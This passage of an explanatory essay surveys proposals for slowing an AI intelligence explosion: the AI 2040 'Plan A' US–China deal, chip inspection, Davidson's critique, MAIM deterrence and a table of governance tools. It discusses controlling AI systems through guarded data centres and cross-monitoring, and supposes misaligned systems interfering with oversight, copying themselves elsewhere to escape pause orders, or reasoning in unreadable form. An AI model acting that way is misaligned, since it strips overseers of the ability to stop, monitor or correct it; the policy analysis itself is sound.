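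Research can also go unnoticed in a data centre that inspectors monitor. They might confirm that it is only running existing models and not training new ones, but an existing model can itself search for better training methods. From outside, it may look much like a model writing software for a bank. Somebody would eventually have to train a model to use the discovery, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that. By then the discovery would already have been made, and each one would make the next secret project easier.

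### A plan for a controlled explosion

The most detailed plan for slowing an intelligence explosion is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, though the project doesn't predict that this will happen.

In the story, an American president proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts because it is losing the race and fears what the United States might do if it won. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the two countries first halt all new training while they declare where their chips are and let each other inspect them. The owners of more than 10,000 top chips, worth about $100 million, report first. Within a year, the inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800 of them.

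Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: countries take whatever time they need for safety, companies publish nearly all their research, AI spreads widely instead of staying with a few owners, and everyone keeps progress reversible. To keep it reversible, the countries improve AI mainly by adding chips, because they can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm. The United States and China set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field.

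For the next few years, an enormous number of these AI systems work on alignment. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten how people are supposed to keep them under control (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The systems stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few things, such as nuclear weapons. Human governments still make policy, but an AI would refuse to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup.

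Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can verify what it does. There is no world regulator. The United States and China have far more say than any other country. Alexander describes the rest as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. People in Brazil, for example, would therefore get many of the benefits of a human-controlled explosion but very little control over it.

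The checking looks affordable. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost up to 1% more, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Alexander thinks the technology would take a year or two to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects some readers' objection that this is the beginning of an "Orwellian dystopia". The thresholds support Alexander, since nobody has 2,800 data centre chips at home. But if better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on far fewer chips, inspectors would have to look in many more places. Alexander gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades.

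Another reason is that some chips would stay hidden. Alexander puts the hidden share at about 1.5%, and the project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. A much longer pause would give the programme time to succeed. Treaties also tend to collapse eventually, so the project prefers a deal that achieves its purpose quickly to an indefinite halt. *Executive summary* quotes the project's view that the choice depends on how stable the deal is and whether more capable AI would help with safety research.

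### If the deal breaks down

Davidson sympathises with Plan A but thinks it could make a later explosion much worse. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the countries would hold back software while the world's stock of chips grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5 × 5) faster than without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks in 2033, or in a day in 2040.

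Those figures assume that nothing else, such as the length of a training run, sets a minimum time. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the explosion taking only a day. If a shortage of chips would have prevented a software explosion, building so many more chips could make one possible. Companies would also know about algorithms that the countries had banned as too dangerous, and a cheat could start using all of them at once.

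Plan A would enforce a deal between the United States and China through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson says each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. A country that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to benefit from breaking it.

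Davidson doubts that this would work. The victim would have to discover the cheating within days, although the cheat might have millions of expert AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The victim would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy its best models elsewhere, and even a three-day delay might be too long. It would also have to be willing to attack. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

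He suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, the countries could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres whenever they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry, and a plan meant to keep people in charge would give AI systems one of its most important decisions.

Davidson leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A at first, by freezing the number of chips and improving software slowly, because governments that change their minds can build more data centres but will be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. But smaller, cleverer models may reason in a form people can't read, while larger ones could reach the same ability and still reason in words. Better software would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

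He also worries that Plan A would help China nearly catch up in both chips and algorithms. If the deal then failed, China might win the race and put the whole world under one dictator. But the chance to catch up also gives China a reason to sign, so removing it would make the deal harder to get.

The plan might never get that far. *Executive summary* quotes the project as expecting strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their secrets and their lead. One reader of the announcement expected that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the private companies rather than leave it to them. A takeover would bring back the danger of a single owner.

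Hamamoto reports that five of the six authors put the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15% and the chance of an all-out race at 25% to 50%. Lifland estimates that an attempt at Plan A would have a 72% chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for the race. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better.

### Deterrence without an agreement

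Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain one another without a treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, each state would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give a rival dominance. A state might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. Since no country could expect to finish such a project undisturbed, none would gain much by trying. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz treats mutually assured compute destruction as a version of the same idea.

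Longterm Wiki lists objections from researchers at MIRI, RAND and IAPS. States may not be able to see what a rival is doing, they haven't said what would provoke an attack, and sabotage could lead to war. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A missile launch is an unmistakable signal, but an AI company that improves its models 10% faster each month gives no such signal, so its rival would have to choose which month to attack.

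Supporters say that MAIM describes a situation that already exists and could encourage states to negotiate. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let others inspect its data centres if this convinces them that an attack is unnecessary. But it also has a reason to hide its best research or scatter it among many small sites. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries at least make clear whether and how they would try to deter a rapid increase in automated AI research. This would reduce the risk that one of them starts a war by mistake.

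Sabotage works better for slowing large training runs than for stopping the spread of ideas. An attacker can disable a data centre, but the company may have copied its algorithms to others. If an intelligence explosion needs only existing chips and better software, the attacker might have to disable most of a country's AI industry to be sure of stopping it.

### What would still work in a fast explosion

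Chan and colleagues say governments must prepare their measures before an explosion begins and activate them as evidence appears. Some of these measures would be nearly useless if nobody had set them up in time.

| Tool | Would it work after a fast AI-driven explosion began? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **A new law or treaty** | No | The explosion could end before anyone agreed on the text |
| **Reports to government** | Only if they were automatic and frequent | A quarterly report could describe systems that were already several generations old |
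| **Embedded evaluators** | Partly | They could raise the alarm early but would need legal power to stop the work |
| **A limit on capability gains** | Only with automatic enforcement | A company could pass the limit between one test and the next |
| **A company's own pause** | Yes, if its leaders noticed the danger and wanted to stop | Its rivals could carry on |
| **An order to pause research workloads** | Yes, if operators had built and practised the procedure | It would fail if the AI systems had copied themselves elsewhere |
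| **The US–China incident channel** | For preventing misunderstandings | Neither side would have time to negotiate new limits |
| **Threats of sabotage** | Probably not | A rival might find out too late or be unable to destroy every copy |
| **Chips that need renewed permission to run** | Yes, if nobody had disabled the mechanism | Research would stop unless somebody actively allowed it to continue |

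Most of these tools depend on somebody noticing a problem, persuading others and giving an order. An AI-driven explosion would leave less time for each step, and a misaligned system could interfere with all of them. Chips that need renewed permission stop the research by default, because the permission runs out if officials are too confused or divided to renew it, or are asleep.

Permits would have to expire often enough to limit how much progress happens between reviews. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a one-month permit would allow ten months' worth of ordinary progress, while a one-day permit would allow only ten days' worth. But an official who has to renew a permit every day may soon start approving it without reading it, and a company could reasonably object if its three-month training run had to pause because the permit office was closed for a public holiday.

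A single government that issued the permits could renew them for its favourite company and let everybody else's lapse. Sharing the power with a court or another country, so that each permit needed two signatures, would make favouritism harder, but either signatory could then stop the research for reasons unrelated to safety.
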